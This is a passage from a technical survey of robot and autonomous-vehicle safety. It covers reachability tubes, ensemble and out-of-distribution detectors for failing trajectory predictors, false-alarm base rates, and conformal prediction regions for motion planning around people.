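The horizon must be long enough for the robot to reach safety. Tian and colleagues' tubes cover two seconds, but the robot in the braking example takes 2.5 seconds to stop. A two-second tube would require a gap of only 3.9 metres. At 4 metres, the robot would be outside the tube but unable to avoid a collision just after the two seconds ended. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a safety system for assisted racing that aims instead to keep the car in states from which it can avoid failure indefinitely.

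Guaranteeing safety for each pair of agents does not guarantee it for the group. A robot between two cars might be able to avoid the one in front by braking and the one behind by keeping its speed, but it cannot do both, even though the situation would be safe according to each pairwise tube. An override can also cause a crash in this way, as when a Zoox test car braked harder than necessary and a motorcycle ran into it.

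The computation needed for a single tube covering the whole group grows exponentially with the number of agents, as it does when forecasting several people jointly. Tian and colleagues describe two cars with five numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each car's speed. With 50 values for each number, a program has to calculate V for about 310 million states. A third car adds four numbers, which multiplies the number of states by 6.25 million.

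Neural networks such as Nakamura and Bansal's can compute the tube without a grid, but only approximately. If the network makes the tube too small, the robot can enter an unsafe state without triggering the monitor, even when every assumption about the other driver is correct.

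## Detecting unfamiliar situations and errors that matter to the plan

A robot that relaxes its worst-case assumptions while its predictor works well needs a way to detect when the predictor stops working. This is hard with neural predictors because their trajectories look just as neat for a scene unlike anything in the training data as for a familiar one. A detector can look for disagreement among several networks, scenes far from the training data, or unusual errors in recent forecasts. Many of the errors it finds will make no difference to the robot, so some detectors instead check whether an error affects the robot's plan.

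### Disagreement among separately trained models

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The networks' forecasts end up similar where training data are plentiful, but little constrains them to match where data are sparse, so disagreement suggests that the training data cover the situation poorly.

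Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this idea to planning for self-driving cars. Their ensemble of networks predicts what an expert driver would do in the car's place, rather than what other road users will do. Each network assigns a log-probability to a possible plan, and the variance of these scores across the ensemble is the warning signal.

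The scores also help the car choose a plan. Suppose three networks score two plans for a roundabout, where higher is better. Plan A gets −1, −1 and −6, and plan B gets −3 from all three. A planner that averages the scores picks A, at −2.7 against −3. A planner that uses each plan's lowest score picks B, at −3 against −6. This second planner also avoids the plan whose scores differ between networks, since the variance is 5.6 for A and zero for B.

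Filos and colleagues tested these planners on CARNOVEL, a benchmark they built in the driving simulator CARLA. The networks learned from one simulated town and then had to drive on kinds of road that the town lacked. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation, over 40 to 70 trials per kind of road.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
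|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, most optimistic score | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

Pessimism doubled the success rate at roundabouts, but the car still failed more than half the time. Its lead on unusual turns could be due to chance, since the standard errors there are 11 to 14 percentage points. To test the warning signal, the researchers collected 50 crashes for each method and checked the scores four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance gave a useful warning, but the probability from a single network did not.

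### Later tests of ensembles

Newer benchmarks often use recordings of real driving. *ControlledShifts* (2026) describes several that hold back certain road layouts, risky scenes or new combinations of conditions for testing. On real recordings, the variance signal did much worse than it had in CARLA.

*Shifts* (2021) introduced a dataset of 600,000 scenes recorded by the self-driving cars of the Russian company Yandex. Its developers adapted the method of Filos and colleagues to forecast other vehicles' paths, trained it on dry days in Moscow, and tested it in other places, including Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, and in rain and snow. In those two cities, the best of five forecast paths was 24% to 31% further from the true path than in Moscow. Yet the uncertainty scores barely separated unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher score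 than a random familiar one, was 49% to 53%, and guessing gives 50%. Ensembles of five networks did no better than single networks.

The developers suggest that ordinary randomness in driving may have swamped the signal. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, separate that randomness from disagreement using entropy, a measure of how spread out a forecast is:

disagreement = entropy of the averaged forecast − average entropy of the separate forecasts

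Suppose two networks forecast whether a car will turn left or right. If both give 50% to each direction, the averaged forecast and each separate forecast have an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives 100% to left and the other gives 100% to right, the averaged forecast is the same, but the separate forecasts have zero entropy, so the disagreement is 0.69.

On real driving recordings, this measure had a correlation of 0.21 to 0.28 with the actual forecast error, compared with 0.04 to 0.17 for the variance used by Filos and colleagues. Total entropy, which includes the ordinary randomness, usually did better, at up to 0.39, but even that correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation in error. The correlation also tended to fall when the researchers corrupted the input, for instance by deleting lanes from the map or reversing a car's past movements, which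 is when a warning is most needed.

How well ensembles work also depends on the predictor. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports promising results for ensembles with Trajectron++, but unimpressive results with a predictor that processes its outputs differently.

Ensembles cannot reveal an error that all their members share. For example, every network trained on the junction recordings described earlier will overestimate how often drivers yield to a robot, so the networks will agree closely on a wrong prediction. Distelzweig and colleagues got the most reliable results from ensembles that combined three different network designs, which are less likely to share mistakes. But different designs trained on the same recordings would still overestimate yielding.

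### Scenes far from the training data

A detector can also measure how closely the current scene resembles the training data. Comparing raw positions and maps reveals little, so the detector usually compares the predictor's internal summaries, which are lists of numbers the network computes from each scene. It learns where the summaries of training scenes cluster and gives a warning when a new one falls in a sparse region.

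This can produce a warning before anyone does anything unexpected, such as when a car enters a city with an unfamiliar road layout. But the summary mainly keeps what helped the network predict its training data. If distinguishing a towed pickup from an ordinary one never helped, the two may get similar summaries, and the scene will look familiar.

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compares such detectors with a new one. On the Shifts recordings, a detector based on clusters of summaries had an AUROC of 57%. The researchers also removed all left turns, all right turns or all fast driving from the training set of another dataset, Argoverse, to test whether detectors would flag the missing behaviour. Three detectors based on summaries scored 53% to 71%.

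The new detector adds a small network that forecasts the second half of a vehicle's observed past from the first half. Because the second half is already known, the detector can calculate how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit it (the size of the gradient), and it uses this as the warning score. The detector scored 71% on Shifts and 70% to 79% on Argoverse. Using the forecast error itself as the warning score gave an AUROC of 51% on Shifts, which is barely better than chance.

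On Argoverse, the score was often lower for unfamiliar scenes than for familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. The researchers attribute this to unstable training after they removed so many recordings. A designer who does not know in advance whether unfamiliar scenes will raise or lower the score cannot use it to set an alarm.

De Vita and colleagues also tested warnings one second before a collision, using 1,000 safe and 1,000 crash episodes in a simulator. The AUROC was 96% at intersections and roundabouts and nearly 100% in merges. One second of warning has limited value for a fast car. If a car travelling at 40 mph starts the gentle braking described earlier one second before it would reach a stationary obstacle, it still hits the obstacle at about 31 mph.

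### Unusual errors in recent forecasts

A robot can also compare its recent forecasts with what people then did, as it does when it infers β. This comparison directly measures whether the predictor is working, whatever causes a failure, and doesn't require access to the network's internal values.

A single large error is weak evidence of model mismatch, because even a good predictor sometimes makes one. Engineers therefore often use a running total called CUSUM. At each step, the detector adds the latest error minus an allowance, never letting the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the usual error is 30 centimetres, the allowance is 50 centimetres and the threshold is 1 metre. One error of 90 centimetres raises the total from zero to 40 centimetres, and two normal steps bring it back to zero. If the errors stay at 90 centimetres, the alarm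 sounds at the third step.

A fixed error threshold works badly if normal errors vary from place to place. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that errors in real driving have distinct low and high modes, and adjusted the threshold to the current mode. Their later work found that the chance of errors switching modes at each step was 15% to 32% on highways but about 90% in areas crowded with pedestrians. A simple detector would therefore go off on busy streets even when the predictor was doing as well as it ever does there.

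*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) proposes a detector that uses pairs of consecutive prediction errors. It compares blocks of 50 errors with the pattern in the training data and adds up the differences, as CUSUM does. It can detect a change in how the errors follow one another even if their average size stays normal. Under the method's assumptions, raising the alarm threshold increases the worst-case detection delay roughly in proportion, but the guaranteed average time before a false alarm grows exponentially. If one threshold guarantees an average of 1,000 blocks before a false alarm, doubling it guarantees about a million.

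The researchers tested the detector by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which raised the forecast error by roughly 150%. The detector's AUROC was 93% on highways and 84% in dense city traffic, compared with 58% to 74% for two methods that judge each moment separately. But with the threshold set to catch 95% of the altered scenes, the detector also flagged 24% of normal highway scenes and 39% of normal city scenes.

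This approach suits lasting changes, such as snow that alters how everyone drives, but it is too slow for sudden ones. At ten measurements a second, 50 errors take five seconds to collect, about as long as a car at 40 mph needs to stop under gentle braking. The robot also cannot measure the error at the end of a five-second forecast until five seconds have passed. Like an inferred β, the approach gives no warning before the first unexpected move.

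### Alarms only for errors that raise the plan's cost

A predictor may expect a car in the next lane to go straight. If the car instead turns left, away from the robot, the forecast is wrong but the robot's plan is as good as before. If it turns right, into the robot's lane, an error of the same size could cause a crash. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) designed a detector that responds only to the second kind of error.

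The planner already has a cost function that penalises things like closeness to other cars and short times to collision. The detector draws sample futures from the forecast and calculates the cost of the robot's plan in each. When the predicted moment arrives, the detector calculates the actual cost and raises an alarm if it is high compared with the sampled costs. A planner that uses sampled futures has already calculated most of these costs, so the check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

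The statistical guarantee concerns whether the actual cost lies in the most costly fraction p of the predicted distribution. With M samples, suppose the detector raises an alarm when the actual cost is at least as high as all but n of them. Then:

- The chance of a false alarm is at most the probability that n or fewer of the M samples fall in the top p.
- The chance of a miss is at most the probability that more than n of them do.

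With p = 5% and 100 samples, an alarm that goes off only when the cost is at least as high as all the samples (n = 0) has a false-alarm bound of 0.6% and a miss bound of 99.4%. If the cost only has to be at least as high as 91 of them (n = 9), the miss bound falls to 2.8% and the false-alarm bound rises to 97.2%. The two bounds always add to 100%, so a designer can have a useful guarantee against false alarms or against misses, but not both. The bounds are loose because they cover the hardest case, a cost right at the 5% boundary.

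The guarantee also doesn't limit how many dangerous errors the detector misses, because a cost in the top 5% of what the predictor expected may be harmless and a lower cost may be dangerous. Farid and colleagues labelled 2,568 forecasts by hand and found errors relevant to the robot's task in 3.5% of them. When they set the detector to miss at most 5% of top-5% costs, it missed 13.9% of these errors. The best setting in hindsight treated roughly the top 35% of costs as abnormal. The table compares detectors at their best settings.

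| Detector | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the robot's plan | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Worst-case reachable tube | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Low predicted probability of what happened | 45.9% | 24.5% |

In a separate set of collision-free recordings of human drivers, the detector based on low predicted probability raised an alarm in 58.5% of forecasts, and the cost-based detector in 5% to 6%. Surprising movements are very common in traffic, but most of them don't affect the plan.

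The cost-based detector still depends on the predictor, which supplies the costs the detector treats as normal. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) applied it to 96 simulated driving scenarios whose drivers behaved differently from those in the predictor's training data, and it flagged all 96. They think the predicted costs had become badly misaligned with the real ones. The number of checks per scenario may also have contributed. If one alarm was enough to flag a 20-second scenario, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of 40 independent checks would flag 87% of scenarios in which nothing was wrong.

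Nakamura and colleagues propose measuring regret instead. After the event, their method asks how likely the planner would have been to choose each action had it known what everyone else would do:

regret = probability of the best action in hindsight − probability of the action taken

In one scenario, the robot wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would move, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic. The difference in the planner's reward between the best action and the one taken was similar in both scenarios (11.4 and 11.7). Regret better reflected how bad the decisions were, at 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve. Only 35% of the scenarios with the largest forecast errors were also among those with the highest regret.

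A robot cannot use regret to detect errors as they happen, because calculating it requires knowing what happened next, but designers can use it to choose training data. Retraining the predictor on the 20 scenarios with the highest regret reduced collision cost by 65% in similar new scenarios, compared with 33% for 20 scenarios chosen at random. Retraining on all 76 available scenarios reduced it by 89%. The comparison used only three test scenarios.

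### Equal errors, unequal plans

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, kept the total size of a model's error fixed to isolate the effect of where the error falls. In their small grid world, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the world. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six do not, such as a colour and the positions of two distracting objects. The researchers added noise to the agent's model, sometimes to the numbers that matter and sometimes to the others.

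| Noise in the model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

Decision-relevant error is the average squared error on the six numbers that matter, weighted by how much each affects the value of the agent's situation. Across 55 models, its rank correlation with the success rate was −0.84, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher success rate. For total error, the correlation was only −0.25.

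Which errors matter depends on the task. With the same model, which had noise in the colour, success fell from 97% to 82% when the colour decided which of two goals was safe.

The design guarantees part of this result, because the planner never reads the six irrelevant numbers. The experiment is useful mainly for showing how large the effect can be when two models look equally accurate. It also needed a world where the researchers knew beforehand what mattered, and their attempt to estimate this from data failed.

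Among the seven models that learned from examples, neither measure reliably ranked the models by success. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error reached the goal only 4% of the time, because its forecasts drifted away from its training data. Another model was trained on random movements, which rarely included the agent picking up a key. Its average errors were small, but it did not predict that the agent would be carrying the key afterwards, so its planner never found a way through the door. Small average errors can also hide a failure to predict a pedestrian's rare turn into the road.

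### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. The table applies the error rates of Farid and colleagues' detector at its best setting (8.4% false alarms and 7.9% misses) to a million forecasts.

| Share of forecasts with a relevant error | Real errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5%, as in their test | 32,235 | 81,060 | 28% |
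| 0.1% | 921 | 83,916 | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 92 | 83,992 | 0.1% |

The detector is equally good in every row. For half the alarms in the last row to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.4% to about 0.009%. A test with equal numbers of safe and crash episodes, like the one by De Vita and colleagues, does not reveal this problem.

Farid and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms before acting. If errors at successive checks were independent, requiring two in a row would cut false alarms from 8.4% to 0.7% and still catch 85% of real errors. But a scene that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a moment later, so false alarms would fall by less than this. Waiting for the second alarm also leaves less time to brake.

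### What to do after an alarm

The best response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. In the middle row of the table, about 110 of every 10,000 alarms are real. Suppose each real error would lead to a crash that hard braking would prevent, but braking hard at a false alarm would cause an equally bad rear-end crash 2% of the time. Braking hard at all 10,000 alarms would prevent about 110 crashes and cause about 198. Suppose also that easing off the accelerator would prevent only half of the crashes but cause one crash for every 5,000 false alarms. It would prevent about 55 crashes and cause about two. If 28% of alarms were real, as in the first row, hard braking would be the better choice, preventing about 2,800 crashes and causing about 140.

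Crashes have happened both when a car responded too late, as Uber's did in Tempe, and when a car braked too hard, as Zoox's test car did in front of a motorcycle. Stopping can also leave a car in a dangerous place, as in Cruise's left-turn crash.

Responding early and gently avoids much of this conflict. Slowing from 40 to 25 mph cuts the braking distance by about 60%, so the car can wait longer for better evidence before it has to brake hard. The car can also leave more room, or plan against the most pessimistic network in an ensemble. But if the alarm means the forecast is unreliable, an emergency plan based on the same forecast may be unreliable too. The worst-case monitors described in the previous section don't depend on the forecast.

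*Shifts* recommends extra caution or help from a remote operator when uncertainty is high, but warns that sudden changes of speed can also be dangerous. Filos and colleagues propose returning control to a human driver and using the driver's actions as new training data. In their simulations, the success rate rose as the car received more of these demonstrations. They warn, however, that a network trained this way can forget what it learned before. Asking for help works only if a person has time to respond. A car at 40 mph travels almost 300 feet in the five seconds a person takes to look up and understand the scene, so it must first slow down or reach a safe place on its own.

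## Calibrated forecasts and prediction regions with guaranteed coverage

An alarm can signal that a forecast is unreliable, but to decide how much room to leave, a robot needs predicted regions that contain people at the stated rate. Engineers can train the predictor to output better-calibrated regions, or they can measure a finished predictor's errors and use them to set the regions. The second approach, conformal prediction, has a mathematical guarantee of coverage, which assumes that new forecasts err in the same way as old ones. The robot's own movements can violate that assumption.

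### Training for calibration

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues, who measured the overconfidence of four pedestrian predictors, also designed a training method to reduce it. The method measures each error in units of the predicted spread. For a true position X, a predicted position μ and a predicted covariance Σ, the squared scaled error is

d² = (X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ)

If the predicted spread is the same in every direction, d is the distance between forecast and truth divided by the standard deviation. If the forecast is a correct two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of people whose d² is at most c is

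1 − exp(−c ÷ 2)

This gives the 39%, 86% and 99% regions, at d = 1, 2 and 3. During training, the method compares the actual share with the ideal share at many values of c, and minimises

w × (average gap between the two shares) + average position error

The weight w is between 1 and 4, depending on the network. If the forecasts are too narrow, too few people have a small d, and if they are too wide, too many do, so the first term penalises both errors. Without the second term, the network could become calibrated by making vague forecasts in the wrong place. A plain count of people would change in jumps, so the method smooths the count to let training adjust the network gradually.

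The table gives averages over the four scenes, with each network trained and tested in the same scene.

| Network | Calibration error, standard training | Calibration error, new training | Found in 99% regions, standard training | Found in 99% regions, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla LSTM | 12.3 points | 5.1 points | 89% | 93% |
| Social-LSTM | 12.0 points | 7.0 points | 89% | 94% |
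| Social-STGCNN | 13.8 points | 9.7 points | 88% | 88% |
| DSTIGCN | 10.9 points | 5.6 points | 77% | 96% |

Calibration error fell by 30% to 59%, but people still left the 99% regions 4% to 12% of the time. The method fits the whole calibration curve, and rare large deviations are only a small part of that curve.

The researchers then placed a simulated robot in 268 scenarios taken from the recordings. Its success rate rose in 10 of the 16 combinations of network and scene, stayed the same in one and fell in five. Across all runs, the collision rate fell from about 16% to 13%. The robot also spent less of its time within 60 centimetres of a person in 14 of the 16 combinations. Its path was longer in 15 of them, usually by less than 5% but in one by 30%.

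The researchers attribute some of the disappointing results to small gains in calibration. In the ETH scene, for example, Social-LSTM's calibration error fell only from 9.1 to 8.8 points, and the robot's success rate dropped from 86% to 82%. But in the UNIV scene, the same network's error fell from 9.8 to 4.2 points, and success stayed at 85%. In HOTEL, three of the four networks did worse after the new training by one to three runs out of 64, which may be due to chance.

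The planner in these tests accepted a predicted collision probability of up to 20%. At that limit, it matters little whether a 99% region really contains 99% of people, so the results may understate how much calibration would help a planner with a 1% limit.

### Regions drawn from past errors

Conformal prediction leaves the predictor as it is and works in four steps:

1. Collect forecasts for people who were not in the training data, and measure how far each forecast was from the person's true position.
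2. Sort these errors and pick one near the top of the list.
3. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast.
4. Plan a route that stays outside the circles, with extra room for the bodies of the robot and the person.

With 99 past errors and a target of 95%, the radius is the 95th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors is therefore 95%. In general, with K past errors and an accepted risk δ, the radius is the error at position

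(K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

This argument does not assume a Gaussian distribution or anything about the quality of the predictor. If the predictor is bad, the region is still valid but large.

A robot usually needs the person to stay inside the regions at every step of its plan. The simplest method splits the allowed risk equally across the steps. For 20 steps and a total risk of 5%, each step gets 0.25%. With 399 past cases, the formula gives position 400 × 0.9975 = 399, so the radius at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. With fewer cases, the position is beyond the end of the list and the region has no limit.

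Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner on this method. At each future step it requires

distance from the robot to the predicted position ≥ safety distance + radius for that step

They proved that if the planner can always find such a route, the robot keeps its safety distance throughout the journey with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee also holds despite the optimiser's curse described earlier. As long as everyone stays inside their region, every route outside the regions is safe, so searching through more routes does not add to the risk.

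The first test used 2,000 simulated cases of three pedestrians for calibration. In 498 of 500 new cases (99.6%), the pedestrians stayed inside the prediction regions for all 20 steps. This is well above the 95% target because splitting the risk equally across steps treats misses at different steps as if they never happened together. People who stray from a forecast at one step usually stray at the next too, so the regions are wider than necessary.

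In the second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and came too close to someone in 1 of 100 runs. This result is encouraging, but the planner departed from the theory. The researchers split the risk over 30 steps, although the drive lasted 60, and for each look-ahead they used the smallest radius calculated at any time. They also let the planner break the distance rule for a penalty, because its model of the car's own motion was inaccurate.

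### When new cases differ from old ones

The guarantee requires that the robot's movements do not change how people move. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. But suppose a robot collects its calibration data while keeping 3 metres away from everyone. People walk straight on, prediction errors are small, and conformal prediction returns a small radius. The robot then uses that radius to pass people at 1 metre, and they start to step aside or stop. The errors grow, and the region no longer contains people as often as guaranteed. Collecting new data at 1 metre would give a larger radius, which would change the plan and people's behaviour again.

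Lindemann and colleagues suggest allowing for some change by enlarging the region so that its coverage guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the calibration data. A simple distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If that distance is at most 3 percentage points, a region with 98% coverage on the old data has at least 95% on the new. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this general kind of robust conformal prediction to planning.

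This works only for small changes. If the distance could be 5 points, the robot would need 100% coverage on the old data, and the region would be unbounded. In the earlier junction example, the share of drivers who yield falls from 90% in the recordings to 50% for a robot that always goes first, so the distance is at least 40 points.

### Adjusting the region during operation

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, let the robot correct the region as it goes. The robot keeps a working risk level δₜ and updates it after each observation:

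δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ × (δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target risk, γ is a learning rate, and eₜ is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working risk level, which enlarges the next region, and a hit shrinks the next region slightly. The rule works even if people change their behaviour because of the robot, since it responds to misses regardless of their cause.

The guarantee is weaker than the original one. It covers only forecasts one step ahead, and only their average over time. Over T steps, average coverage is at least

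1 − δ − (δ₀ + γ) ÷ (T × γ)

where δ₀ is the starting risk level. With δ and δ₀ at 5% and γ at 0.05, the last term is 2 ÷ T. Over 1,000 steps, that is 0.2 percentage points. Over 20 steps, which is one second for a planner that runs 20 times a second, it is 10 points, so the guaranteed coverage is only 85%.

Coverage averaged over time also doesn't show when the misses happen. A rule that drew an unlimited region 95% of the time and an empty region the other 5% would have 95% coverage but be useless for planning. Adaptive conformal prediction is much better than that, but its regions shrink while people walk predictably, so misses tend to happen when someone suddenly changes behaviour.

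The region can also grow too abruptly. Suppose the robot keeps its last 30 errors and uses the settings above. At a working risk of 5%, the radius is the largest of the 30 errors. One miss lowers the working risk to 0.25%, and the radius would then have to be the 31st smallest error. Only 30 are stored, so the region has no limit until the robot has had 12 hits in a row. Dixit and colleagues cap the region at the largest error that is physically possible. A learning rate of 0.005 would avoid this jump, but the last term of the guarantee would be 11 ÷ T, or 55 percentage points over one second.

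Dixit and colleagues tested their method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. At risk limits of 2.5% and 5%, the planner found a valid plan in 84% and 81% of runs, compared with 97% and 98% for a planner that assumed Gaussian errors. Counting only runs with a valid plan, the drone avoided the frisbee at least 99% of the time and needed less room than with the competing planners. The researchers attribute the runs without a valid plan to sudden changes in the size of the prediction regions. Because a frisbee does not react to a drone, the test does not show how well the method works around people who respond to the robot.

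*CoCoNav*, a 2026 system for robots in crowds, addresses both the sudden growth and the missing plans. It adjusts the radius directly, so that a miss normally adds a limited distance, and applies a correction based on how far the total number of misses exceeds the target. Its planner tries to avoid the regions but can propose routes through them, so it always has a candidate route. The system then checks that route against the regions. If the route fails, the system checks simple alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, the robot brakes and records that it had no certified action.

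The developers compared this with the older adaptive method in a simulated crowd of eight people moving in random directions. The older method's regions repeatedly became unlimited in size, and its robot reached the goal in only 20% of runs, taking 59 seconds on average. With the new method, the robot reached the goal in every run, taking 29 seconds on average. Its collision rate was 20%, against 10% for the older method, since a run with a collision can still count as a success. With about ten runs per setting, these rates probably represent two collisions and one, so the experiment shows that the new method is faster but doesn't show that it is safer.

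CoCoNav's guarantee limits the share of time in which the robot is too close to someone to at most

δ + rₜ + share of steps with an untracked person + share of steps without a certified action

The last two terms make the guarantee more realistic, since a robot cannot calibrate forecasts for people it hasn't detected. But the published results do not include either share, so readers cannot calculate the bound from them. The term rₜ shrinks to zero very slowly. If the constant that controls it is 1, rₜ is 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and still 11 points after a million. A smaller constant tightens the bound but makes the region change more sharply after misses.

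### Including people's reactions

A robot can also predict how people will react to a plan before carrying it out. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot makes a plan, simulates how the crowd would respond, and measures the predictor's errors in the simulation. It uses those errors to set new radii, plans again, and repeats the process. The guarantee holds only if the process converges, meaning the latest plan leads to the same behaviour as the previous one.

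The researchers ran 100 simulated trips through a crowd of ten and counted how often, for each person, all five steps of the forecast were inside the regions. The rate was 93%, compared with 85% when the calibration data came from a crowd without a robot. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of trips, compared with 99% when it used the data from the crowd without a robot. Better coverage therefore did not reduce failures in this setting, where they were already rare.

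These results have two limits. First, the researchers accepted a 5% risk for each person at each step, so the guaranteed coverage for one person over five steps was 75%, which even calibration on data without a robot achieved. For ten people over five steps, the formula gives 1 − 0.05 × 10 × 5, which is negative, so the robot had no guarantee for the crowd as a whole. A 95% guarantee for the whole crowd would require a risk of 0.1% per person and step. Second, the test crowd followed the same rules as the crowd in the robot's simulation, so the robot's model of how people would react was almost perfect, and Huang and colleagues expect real crowds to be harder.

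Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, replace the simulation with a limit on how strongly people can react. The robot begins with a very cautious radius and carries out the same plan many times. It then calculates the radius q that would have been right for that plan. It can't simply switch to q, because the new plan will change people's behaviour. If reducing the radius from r to r′ can move people by at most κ × (r − r′), the new radius has to satisfy

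r′ ≥ q + κ × (r − r′)

The smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κ × r) ÷ (1 + κ)

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the starting radius was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first value of q was 1.31 metres. The first update therefore reduced the radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) ÷ 1.6, or 3.82 metres, and after five updates it was about 1 metre. Unlike a guarantee about the long-run average, this guarantee applies to each new plan from its first use.

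In a second simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the predictor ignored the car. The target was 90% coverage. Prediction regions with a fixed radius of 0.54 metres, based on old data, contained almost none of the pedestrian's paths. When the researchers recalculated the radius after each plan but made no allowance for the next plan, coverage was near zero in the early rounds and recovered later. With the allowance, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed on target throughout.

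These coverage failures were often harmless and did not necessarily lead to collisions, because the simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car. In the quadcopter simulation, no method had any collisions, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid crashes and changed their behaviour little. The main benefit there was that the robot could reach a smaller radius and make faster progress.

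The method requires many repetitions of each plan. The robot ran each one 200 times with the quadcopters and 1,000 times with the pedestrian before updating it, which is feasible for a fixed route in a warehouse but not for a single encounter on a street. The limit κ also depends on the assumption that small changes in the plan cause small changes in the other agents' behaviour. A pedestrian who crosses if the gap in traffic is 3 seconds and waits if it is 2.9 violates this assumption, because a tiny change in the car's speed can decide whether they step into the road.

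*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the idea of limiting reactions and extends it to missions with several robots. It also describes methods that reweight old cases according to how likely they would be under the new plan. Reweighting avoids a fixed limit on reactions, but it can't help if the old data contain nothing like the new plan, for example if the plan takes a robot within 1 metre of someone and it has never been that close to anyone before.

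### Average coverage and the dangerous case

Even when every assumption holds, 95% coverage is an average over all the cases a robot meets. Suppose 960 out of 1,000 people in a corridor walk straight on, with forecast errors below 30 centimetres, and 40 turn suddenly, with errors above 1 metre. The 95th percentile error is below 30 centimetres, so a region with that radius covers 95% of people but none of the 40 who turn, who are the ones the robot might hit.

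Raising the target to 99% would cover 30 of the 40 people who turn. But the radius would then exceed 1 metre for everyone, including the 960 people who don't need it, and the robot would probably freeze in a busy corridor.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between average coverage and coverage on individual trips. With an adaptive method, coverage in a crowd of ten averaged 91%. In crowds of five, where the robot had fewer recent errors to learn from, coverage fell below the 75% minimum on a notable number of trips.

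Chance differences in the calibration data add to the variation. With 99 past errors, the 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 the robot might have collected. For any one set, the true coverage has a 90% chance of lying between 91% and 98%, and the robot can't determine where in that range it falls. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for this by setting the region's size with a larger past error. With 200 cases and a target of 90%, they use the 198th smallest error instead of the 181st, which makes them 95% confident that the region for that plan has 90% coverage.

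A designer can improve coverage in dangerous situations by calibrating them separately, for example with one radius for people near a crossing and another for people on an open pavement. Each group then needs its own data, at least 399 cases in the 20-step example. The robot also has to identify each person's group in advance, which it can't do for people who show no sign of turning until they turn.

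The two approaches can be combined. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that correcting a finished predictor doesn't make its forecasts more informative. But if the predictor already gives wider forecasts to people who are harder to predict, the designer can sort the scaled errors d instead of the errors in metres. With 99 cases, if the 95th smallest d is 3, the robot draws a region of three predicted standard deviations around each person, which is 30 centimetres for someone with a predicted standard deviation of 10 centimetres and 1.5 metres for someone with one of 50 centimetres. In the corridor, this would help only if something the sensors can detect, such as a glance towards a door, led the predictor to widen its forecast before the person turned.

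## Policies built on a wrong model of a partner or opponent

A robot that forecasts what people will do before each move can allow for a wider range of actions when they surprise it. Many game-playing programs and some robots make no separate forecast during use and instead follow a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. They learn this policy by practising with simulated people or other programs. If those practice partners behave differently from real ones, the error becomes part of the policy.

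The damage from a wrong model depends on whether the other player is an opponent or a partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program that assumes a perfect opponent picks a move worth at least 3 points, and the program gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, a program that assumes a perfect partner picks a move that should earn 8 points, but both players get 1, the worst result in the game, when the partner makes a mistake.

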